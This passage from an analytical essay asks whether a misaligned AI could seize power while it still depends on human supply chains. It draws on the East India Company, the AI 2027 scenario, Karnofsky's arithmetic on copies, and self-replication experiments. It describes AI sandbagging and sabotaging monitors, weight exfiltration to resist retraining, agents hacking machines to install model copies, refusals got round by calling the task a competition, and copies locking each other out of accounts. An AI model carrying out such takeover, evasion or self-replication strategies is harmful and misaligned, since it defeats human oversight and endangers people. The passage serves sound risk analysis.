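Lee doubts that the profits from automation would be so large. He expects chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for when a machine breaks, so replacing them might save salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects the main obstacle may be getting Taiwanese expertise to places such as America. If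 so, that seems to help Cotra's case, because companies would have a strong reason to build that expertise into AI systems. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that the incentive is weaker for the thousands of obscure parts and materials further up the supply chain. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over the work of making them.

Learning by trial and error would be slow even for a very intelligent system. Engineers can test a single step quickly, but some mistakes show up only in a finished chip, up to six months after the wafer entered the factory. AI Impacts argues that an AI would also have to test its whole supply chain before relying on it, because otherwise its survival would depend on skills it had never used. But copying would help a good deal, because once one copy of a model had learned the right settings for a machine, every other copy could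 have them, whereas a human expert has to train each successor.

In Lee's thought experiment, all the workers disappear at once, which is the most severe loss possible. A patient AI could instead work beside them for years and learn from their corrections. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that a sudden break with humanity would fail than that a gradual one would.

### How many people the chain needs

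Cotra proposes measuring dependence by the number of people needed to sustain the AI population. She would like to map what people and machines do at each step of the whole chain, and then track the number as it falls. Her guess for today is tens of millions, which Lee did not dispute. But Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

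Nobody seems to have made such a map. The closest thing is Globaia's 2026 online atlas, which marks about 400 mines, factories, offices and other sites and rates how fragile parts of the chain are, but does not appear to count workers. Company reports are no substitute. TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people, but many of the 12,682 different products TSMC made for 534 customers in 2025 had nothing to do with AI. Neither company's figure includes its suppliers' workers or the people who feed, house and transport its own staff.

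The number of people an AI needs also depends on how long it has to last. To run for five years on existing chips, it would mainly need data centre technicians, power plant staff, repair crews and the people who supply them. It could do without quartz miners, ASML and TSMC. That might mean far fewer than tens of millions of people, though any figure would be a guess. To grow for fifty years, it would need nearly everyone in the supply chain, or machines that could replace them.

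Cotra cares how many people an AI would need because the number affects how it could get their help. If it needs tens of millions, it must have something close to a functioning economy, and many of those people would have to keep working for a ruler they might hate. If it needs only thousands, a small group of volunteers or captives could be enough. She suggests that people without special training might be able to do the work if the AI watched through head-mounted cameras and gave them instructions through earpieces.

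Lee accepts that AI-directed labour of this kind could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is so scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there when the equipment jams. Work on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces all over the world also has to be done on site, and a few thousand captives in one place could not reach these sites.

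## AI companies and the human economy as a supply base

An AI would not have to capture the workers who keep it running if other people were already paying them. AI companies pay them today, with money from investors and customers, and would keep paying them to run a misaligned AI as long as the companies did not know it was misaligned. This weakens the objection's second premise, that a misaligned AI has no home society, because a large part of the human economy might unknowingly support it as a home society would.

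### From investment to the next model

Technology companies and their investors pay for data centres, chips and electricity. A developer uses some of this compute to train a model, and customers pay to use copies of it. Their payments, and investment made in the hope of larger ones, finance more data centres and a more capable model.

The biggest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment, and hundreds of millions of people use AI products every week. Part of the spending depends on investors who expect future profits, and they could lose confidence for reasons unrelated to misalignment. An AI would then keep the chips already installed but get fewer new ones.

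None of these payments depends directly on a model's goals. Customers pay for work, and developers release a model if it scores well on tests of ability and passes their safety checks. A misaligned model could do both. It would then get the same chips, electricity and repairs as any other model without having to arrange for them, whereas Cortés had to send money to Hispaniola for horses.

Companies may replace the workers an AI depends on. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI systems can do all of it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. Developers could take over any step whose owners were slow to change. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. If she is right, people would give up their power to withhold labour because automation saves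 money, without any AI having to persuade them.

An AI that receives supplies does not control them. Engineers decide how many copies run, and most copies work on tasks set by customers. An AI with plans of its own would have to divert some of the compute those copies use, or wait until people gave it more authority. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, METR found that AI agents inside four AI companies could start small unauthorised deployments but would probably not keep them hidden from an active investigation.

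### Clive and the East India Company

Robert Clive is a famous example of an agent who used his employer's resources to seize power. In June 1757 he led soldiers of the English East India Company against the ruler of Bengal, then India's richest province, and overthrew him. In the popular version, the Company had sent him to Bengal to trade and told him to keep out of local politics.

The East India Company's directors in London wanted their employees to keep out of politics, because the Company existed to buy goods in Asia and sell them elsewhere, and conquest looked expensive. *The Origins of British Empire in India* (Marshall, 1996) explains that the directors sent more recruits to India in the 1740s because of a war with France, but ordered their employees to use these forces only for defence. They constantly warned against getting involved in Indian politics or taking territory.

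Clive's orders, however, came from Madras, the Company's main settlement in southern India. In June 1756 Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, had captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta, and the council at Madras sent Clive and a naval squadron to recover it. By one of the council's counts, he had 528 soldiers, 109 artillerymen and 940 sepoys, or Indian troops. S. C. Hill quotes a letter that the council wrote three days before the fleet sailed in *Bengal in 1756-57* (1905). The council wanted the Company's men in Bengal to accept a satisfactory peace if the nawab offered one, but it also advised them to join forces with anyone there who resented his government or had a claim to his throne.

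Clive retook Calcutta in January 1757, and the nawab signed a treaty in February. The Company's committee in Calcutta sent William Watts, an experienced employee, to the nawab's court with further demands. Hill recounts that Watts immediately bribed the nawab's head spy. By June the Company had a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. On 23 June, Clive led about 2,000 sepoys and 900 Europeans against the nawab's much larger army at Plassey. UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* describes the result as settled long before the soldiers arrived. Mir Jafar became nawab under the Company's protection.

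Historians disagree about who was mainly responsible for the plot. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020) of William Dalrymple's history of the Company names the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers in Bengal, as the instigators. The Lowy Institute's *Book review* of the same history reports that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million. Dawn's *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy* disputes accounts, including Marshall's, that trace the plot mainly to discontented men at the nawab's court, and puts more weight on the Company's own employees, who feared losing trade to the French.

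Marshall concludes that nobody in Britain planned or directed the conquest, and that official policy opposed such conquests but never reversed them. Britain also supplied much of the force that made them possible. The popular account of Clive as a lone rogue is right that the directors did not want conquest, but he did not act alone. His immediate superiors had encouraged him to look for allies against the nawab, and other employees helped to arrange the plot.

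It also makes the conquest seem more sudden than it was. The Company did not formally take over Bengal's civil administration until 1765, after another war, when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes, about £3 million a year. Clive had raised the possibility of British rule in 1759, but according to Marshall he did not seriously plan it until 1765.

The East India Company's directors had two problems that AI developers might recognise. They could not supervise their employees' decisions, because they knew little about India and news from there reached them slowly. They also wanted safe trade but could not stop their employees from profiting by war. After Plassey, the army and the navy each had about £275,000 to share out, and Clive and other commanders also received large personal payments. Training an AI can go wrong in a similar way if the behaviour that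 earns the highest scores differs from the behaviour the developers want.

### A conquest that people pay for

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, describes how a misaligned AI might use its developer's trust. In the worse of its two endings, people build most of what the AI needs in order to operate without them.

By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it does not try to escape from its data centre, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility, including the design of the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect and serve Agent-4.

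OpenBrain's staff find warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting patterns linked to deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model, Agent-3. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

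At the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and generals. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 the United States and China set up special zones for new factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work there for very high pay. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The American and Chinese AIs then make a secret deal at people's expense, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

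A scenario can show how such events might fit together, but not how likely they are. Agent-5 mostly gives good advice and lobbies, and *AI 2027* argues that the story would still make sense if it lobbied no better than a typical professional. The story is weaker after the vote. OpenBrain has found good evidence against Agent-4, a whistleblower has made it public, and two committee members could have stopped the model by changing sides. Yet for more than two years nobody finds anything that changes the decision. This is partly because Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring, so the story depends heavily on how well it can do that.

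### Losing power without an invader

People might also hand power to AI systems that have no plan to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because they need people. In the United States, pay for workers equals about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs a good deal of cooperation.

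Votes, strikes and boycotts also give people influence. But Kulveit and colleagues think this underlying need for people may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

If AI systems could do most work better and more cheaply than people, the need for human workers would shrink. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that did not. Companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted, because workers would earn less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could demand laws to protect their jobs, but the companies that gained most from automation would have more money to spend opposing them.

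Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well on investments or government payments but no longer decide much. In their worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The objection about home societies does not apply here, because nobody mounts an expedition. There would also be no obvious moment to cut off supplies, since each step would benefit whoever took it. The AI systems would not have to be misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of loss could happen even if every system followed its designers' intentions.

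The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed electricians, miners and repair crews, those workers would keep some bargaining power, though office workers might lose theirs. A slow process also gives people many chances to change course. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably answer that the economy, culture and government would weaken together, so people could not easily use one to repair another. It is hard to judge in advance how strong that effect would be.

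### When the supplier is also the target

The comparison with Clive is weakest on the question of who lost. The directors had not wanted Bengal, but their Company became far more powerful by taking it, and Clive had no wish to overthrow them. A misaligned AI that took over the world would take it from its developer as well as from everyone else. A developer that understood this would have a much stronger reason to stop the AI than the directors had to stop Clive.

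A developer could also act much faster. News from Bengal took months to reach London, but a developer can monitor its models continuously and cut their power in minutes. Speed could also favour the AI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so if a committee needs a week to meet, they have the equivalent of about a year to think. How much that would help them depends on what they could do in that week without being detected.

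A developer might know about the danger and still hesitate to act because of the cost. In 1756 the East India Company's directors told a British minister that the government's duties on Asian goods came to four times what the Company paid its shareholders. The Company also helped to manage the national debt. By 1773 people were saying that losing India would bankrupt the nation. That year the Company ran out of money and got a bailout, according to the Lowy Institute review. Many people in Britain disliked its conquests, but the government thought it could not afford to let the Company fail.

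People whose economy relied on AI might be similarly reluctant to turn it off. But they could get rid of one model without giving up all AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team asks only to go back to Agent-3, which would slow the company's research but leave it with a very capable system. Switching would be much harder if the suspect model did work that no older or rival model could do. It would also achieve less if the replacement had the same kind of training and similar faults. Agent-3, for example, is also misaligned, though it is not plotting against anyone.

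Competition between suppliers could help or hurt. *AI 2027* has one American company well ahead of the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, has three, two of them only a month behind the leader. Customers who stopped trusting one company's model could then easily switch to another's, and each company would have a reason to expose its rivals' failures. But each would also have more to lose by pausing, just as OpenBrain's managers fear losing their lead to China.

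Siraj-ud-daula had trouble with divided rivals of this kind. The French had a settlement near Calcutta and were at war with Britain, so they seemed his natural allies. Early in 1757 he offered them the town of Hugli if they would join him. Hill writes that they either refused or promised only to resist any British move up the river. Their superiors in southern India had forbidden them to attack the British and sent almost no reinforcements. In March the British attacked the French settlement, and Siraj-ud-daula faced Clive at Plassey with little French help.

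People who supply an AI are in some ways more like the nawabs than the directors, because Bengal had helped to support the Company that conquered it. British merchants trading on their own account had brought little money from home and borrowed heavily from Indians. In *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, an undergraduate thesis based partly on Company records, Welsch (2010) argues that profits from trade in the north helped to pay for the army that Madras later sent against Bengal. Siraj-ud-daula's grandfather and predecessor, Alivardi Khan, suspected that the Europeans wanted to seize India's coasts, and he tried to manage the danger through close commercial ties instead of war.

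Siraj-ud-daula turned against the Company soon after he came to power. He easily took Calcutta less than a month after leaving his capital, and most of its defenders, including most of the officers, fled. But the Company still had ships and soldiers at Madras, where he could not reach them. A misaligned AI whose copies all ran in its developer's own data centres would have no comparable base out of the developer's reach.

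## Copies and self-replication as a source of reinforcements

An AI would have little use for a base beyond its developer's reach if it had no forces to put there. Cortés and William Walker both needed a steady supply of recruits to replace their losses. An AI could get recruits by copying itself, which takes minutes or hours, as long as it can find chips to run the copies.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. Unlike a better-known argument, his did not rely on AI far more intelligent than any person. He assumed only that there would be huge numbers of AI systems able to do whatever a person can do from a computer, and that they would work together against people.

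### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. A developer who can afford to train a model once could therefore use the same amount of computation to run a great many copies:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds of running)

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computation would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

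At first, there would therefore be fewer copies than people. Karnofsky expected the copies to catch up by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the same chips. These two methods together could bring the total into the billions.

Both inputs are assumptions about a system that might appear around 2036, and Karnofsky based them on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. The compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. The training compute is about ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky adds that using central estimates throughout would give more copies, which implies a much larger training run. Karnofsky's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, although even 30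 million skilled workers would be formidable.

The 10^30 operations measure the total work of training, so the number of chips depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, it would have needed four times as many chips, enough to run over a billion copies. In practice the numbers would be lower, because chips usually get less done per second when they run a model than when they train one. A reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if the developer had spent nearly all its money on training. He replied that a developer with such a valuable system could probably raise as much again, and that computing would soon get cheaper.

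Far fewer agents than Karnofsky calculated have run together so far. OpenAI was running roughly 10,000 at once in September 2026, about 1/30,000 of his figure. Its chips might have supported more, since the number partly reflects how many agents the company had a use for.

Karnofsky compared his AI population to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison makes it easy to see why software without bodies could be dangerous. But it also gives the attackers a home society that nobody on Earth could reach, with its own farms and power stations, while AI systems would run in buildings that people own.

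Karnofsky recognised that people could unplug servers, so he thought a hostile AI population would need property that was safe from shutdown, perhaps in the name of human allies. He thought a fairly modest amount might house a huge number of copies, but the 300 million in his calculation would need a lot of hardware with current chips. At 10^14 operations a second each, they would need 3 × 10^22 operations a second in total. A recent Nvidia chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 at best, so the copies would occupy about 12 million chips, which would draw at least 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Better chips and more efficient models would reduce this, and a smaller population would be easier to hide. But all 300 million copies could hardly exist unless people built the data centres and power stations for them, or at least allowed the AIs to build them.

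### What a new copy brings and what it needs

A new copy of a model can do everything the original could from the moment it starts, whereas a Mamluk recruit needed years of training before he was useful. But the new copy does not automatically gain what other copies have just learned. If one copy works out how to fix a machine, that knowledge stays in its own session unless the copy writes it down where others can read it or someone trains it into new weights.

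Copies can also divide up work. *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives* describes a scenario in which a model does 50 years of thinking in a week by spreading it over thousands of copies. At human speed, that would take about 2,600 copies. Dividing work this way is very useful for searching a large body of software for flaws, because each copy can take a different part. It helps less when each step depends on the result of the last. For example, a mistake in a chip factory may take months to show up, and 2,600 copies could not shorten that wait.

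In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent took 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy of a model on another machine. Human populations grow far more slowly. Pitcairn's, for example, doubled about every 24 years between 1790 and 1856. Renting a suitable chip for the smaller models in the experiments cost $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. One chip can often serve several copies at once, so each copy may cost less.

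A human population with land and tools can produce much of what its next members will need, as on Pitcairn, where the children grew up and planted yams. A new AI copy uses a chip and electricity but produces neither, so copying alone only fills hardware that already exists. Copies might earn money, design better chips or direct workers, but people or machines still have to make the chips, generate the power and replace what breaks. Fast copying therefore does not give an AI population the independence that Pitcairn's had.

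### RepliBench

A developer can stop the extra copies of its model that it starts. To get reinforcements beyond its developer's control, an AI would need to self-replicate, which means setting up a working copy of a model on another computer without human help.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing the model on it and keeping access to the compute. Some tasks involve passing a financial service's identity checks or renting compute from a cloud provider.

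AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives combined results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it there.

A model that can do each stage fairly well may still fail to complete them all. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time if the chances were independent. The real tasks would also be harder, because AISI uses simplified versions and a model at large would have to avoid detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world,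 or that it would try to without prompting. AISI had seen no model attempt this spontaneously.

### Twenty-one models on a cluster

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for copying that nobody had explicitly requested. They gave 21 models the job of running an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages together. Each model faced two situations, ten times each.

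In the first, the service was overloaded. Each model had to bring the load back to a healthy level, which is normally done by starting more instances of the service. The researchers counted how often a model started more than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 added two in every trial, which was enough. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, added an average of 6.6 and exceeded the requirement every time.

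In the second situation, an automatic process kept shutting instances down, and each model had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now started too many instances in 90 per cent of trials, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. A model's restraint in one situation was evidently a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, since both tasks called for extra instances. Starting seven when three would do wastes resources, but an inexperienced engineer might make the same mistake. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran on their developers' own hardware, outside the cluster, and the instances they started contained the software that calls the model but not its weights. The results for these models therefore don't meet Zhang and colleagues' own definition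 of self-replication, which includes copying the weights.

A follow-up test is more informative about control. The researchers repeated the overload task but forbade the models to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini started new instances in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped doing so entirely. According to the study's text, the Claude models as a group obeyed the ban perfectly, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 starting new instances in every trial.

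The researchers then threatened to shut down any model that failed. They interpret o4-mini's response as a sign that a model may ignore limits to preserve itself. But o4-mini started new instances in three trials rather than two, and that difference could easily be chance.

### Palisade's test

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole process, including breaking into the machine the agent would copy itself to. Earlier experiments had given the model access to the target machine. In one of these, a Qwen model succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

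Each run used two machines on an isolated network. One held the model's files, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and install a working model there. The agent had to find the flaw and decide how to transfer the files, which came to about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. The researchers tracked eight steps, four for the break-in and four for the installation, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request.

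The Qwen models could copy themselves because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Claude and GPT could not, because their developers keep the weights private. Claude and GPT installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
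|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
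| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline success rates of 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for GPT-5.4 exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is the right way to measure what a model can do once it cooperates. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, but Palisade could often get round a Qwen model's refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. Anyone can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model.

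The Claude models differed mainly in what they could do after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of the 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but then usually failed to get the model working. Most of the improvement from 6 to 81 per cent came from getting better at moving large files and setting up software, ordinary engineering skills that developers have strong commercial reasons to improve.

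Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With the larger Qwen model, 9 per cent of runs succeeded on a second target and 6 per cent on a third, not counting refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then stopped it. This chain shows that the process can work, but its success rate can't be estimated from one example.

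The most important limit on self-replication as a source of reinforcements is that Claude and GPT installed a different, weaker model instead of copying themselves. It is as if Cortés had sent for Spaniards and received untrained men with no particular reason to follow him. To copy itself, a model like Claude Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after testers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in a comparison group was 0.5 per cent. So a model may try to take its weights under certain conditions, but a test that gives it the opportunity doesn't show how hard it would be to get past a company's real defences.

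### Outside doubts and a test on television boxes

The machines in Palisade's test were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, lacked the defences companies normally use, and kept its login details where few real applications would. The researchers pointed the agent at a machine they knew had a powerful enough chip. They suspect finding such machines would be the main obstacle on the open internet, because few servers there have suitable chips.

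Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two outside experts who accept the result but play down the danger. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says the AI strung together fairly standard hacking steps. He says a large model is much harder to spread than a small computer virus, and thinks the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to replicate this way. He is more worried about criminals with AI tools than about AI acting for itself. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, calls the system "a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to another.) He thinks the new development is how fast the success rate rose.

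Experts also told Live Science that moving such large files across a monitored network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, long enough for hundreds of copying attempts. But that figure covers intruders of every kind, most of which do not take over an expensive chip that its owner wants to use. An owner might notice within hours that a chip was running somebody else's work.

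Five months later, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto household devices without powerful chips, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They expect such a population to double in days rather than hours, and it would have no central point where people could switch it off.

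The evidence comes from three experiments. In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) worked out how to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers then split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, enough for about 25,000 words a day. Finally, agents tried to spread through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the process.

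The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The imitation devices had an entrance that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes their result an upper limit. The devices were also too small for GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

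Kurtzer is right that this was not full self-replication, since the model directing the work never moved. But he is too dismissive if he means that the experiments show nothing. They tested parts of the process separately, much as RepliBench does, and the parts worked. Assuming that small models would keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expected one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

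The television boxes partly address Watkins's objection about hardware, but they are very slow. If an agent needed 300,000 tokens to break into a device and set up a copy, 15 boxes would take about nine days to generate them. A population like that might be hard to remove, but it would be a poor substitute for a large skilled workforce.

### How far a runaway population could grow

In 2024, before any model had completed the process that Palisade tested, METR analysed how large a runaway population of AI agents might grow. Air and colleagues credit that analysis with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. AI companies have since given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved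 it to a category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

In theory, a population of AI copies that doubled every hour would grow from one to more than a million in 20 hours. If it doubled every three days, this would take two months. But at the hourly rate, the population would run out of suitable machines long before it reached a million.

The number of copies would grow only if each copy made, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shut it down. A copy would need just over three attempts at a success rate of 33 per cent, and about seventeen at 6 per cent, the rate on Palisade's third target. Those rates come from machines with planted flaws and no defences, so a copy in the real world would probably need many more attempts. Defenders could stop the growth without finding every copy if they found copies faster than new ones appeared.

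Copies could also rent hardware instead of stealing it. At $1 to $2 an hour per chip, an income of $100 million a year would pay for about 6,000 to 11,000 chips running continuously. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need over a thousand times as many chips, and faster ones. A runaway population might reach that scale if it became very good at earning money, but it would then be one of the world's largest customers for compute. Governments could also restrict the sale and rental of advanced chips once they knew about the danger. The runaway copies would then have only older chips, which would wear out, while people kept getting new ones.

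The copies would run on rented or stolen hardware that other people own and maintain. A cloud provider can cancel an account, and the owner of a stolen machine can wipe it. Owners also pay for the electricity and repairs. A runaway population would depend on what it could take from others, rather as the Catalan Company did in Thrace.

An AI's copies would be more useful as a reserve than as an army. Like the Spaniards who retreated from Florida to Cuba, copies scattered over several countries might survive a failed attempt to seize power, even if they were too few or too slow to try again soon. Deleting the running copies of an open-weight model would not eliminate it, because its weights would still be on public websites. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from such a site instead of copying them from the first machine. A file of weights on a forgotten disk could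 survive for years, though a person or an AI that was still running would have to load it.

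## Whether AI systems would act as one people

Copies of an AI spread across several countries would be useful as a reserve only if they kept the same goals. Cortés could use Narváez's men as soon as he took them over because they already shared his language, religion, king and hope of getting rich.

AI systems have much less in common than the members of a human society do. Their dispositions come from human writing and a company's training, and they have no earlier shared history. Copies of a model also work for different customers, on tasks that can conflict. But those copies run on identical weights, so if training has given the model a goal, every copy has it, and nobody needs to recruit or persuade them. Copies may also reach the same conclusion from the same facts without communicating.

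Sharing a goal is different from coordinating on a plan, and both are different from caring what happens to other copies, including future ones. Pizarro and Almagro both wanted Cuzco, so they fought over it. Mercenaries can carry out a plan together without caring about one another. By late 2026, AI agents had coordinated on plans that nobody gave them, and had protected other AI systems in ways that look like care. The evidence did not yet show copies keeping a common goal across tasks, or caring about successors that did not exist.

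### Copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test of whether identical copies take each other's side. Researchers gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model.

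The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked the others out. In one of these runs, the copies agreed to a contest between their three versions, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The winner had looked for a contest that seemed fair but would favour its own language.

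These copies had identical weights but did not become allies, because each took its goal from its instructions. The researchers gave the copies conflicting instructions, so the test can't show what copies would do if training had given them a common goal that mattered more to them than their tasks. The truces are some evidence that newer models are better at settling disputes among themselves, although the copies also often asked a human to step in.

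### When copies think alike

Copies that reason alike can overload a shared resource by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When agents running one OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. Server A rejected ten of them, which all switched to B. Server B then rejected eight, which all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

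In another version, nine agents remained for the last round and learned that A, which had been out of order, was working again. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Nine agents could finish eight jobs if seven went to A and two went to B. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose A, so they finished only six jobs and B sat idle. An agent that expected the others to choose A could have gone to B and been certain to succeed, instead of having a six-in-nine chance at A. When the researchers tested two other models and gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, the agents spread out and finished more jobs.

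A plan usually needs people in different places doing different things, so thinking alike is not enough. These agents could not talk to each other, but copies that were able to communicate would presumably find it easy to take turns.

Thinking alike might still help copies that wanted to find each other secretly. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies that could not communicate might similarly guess where the others would leave a message.

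### Teams that neglect the whole

Copies of a model often work badly together even when they can communicate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

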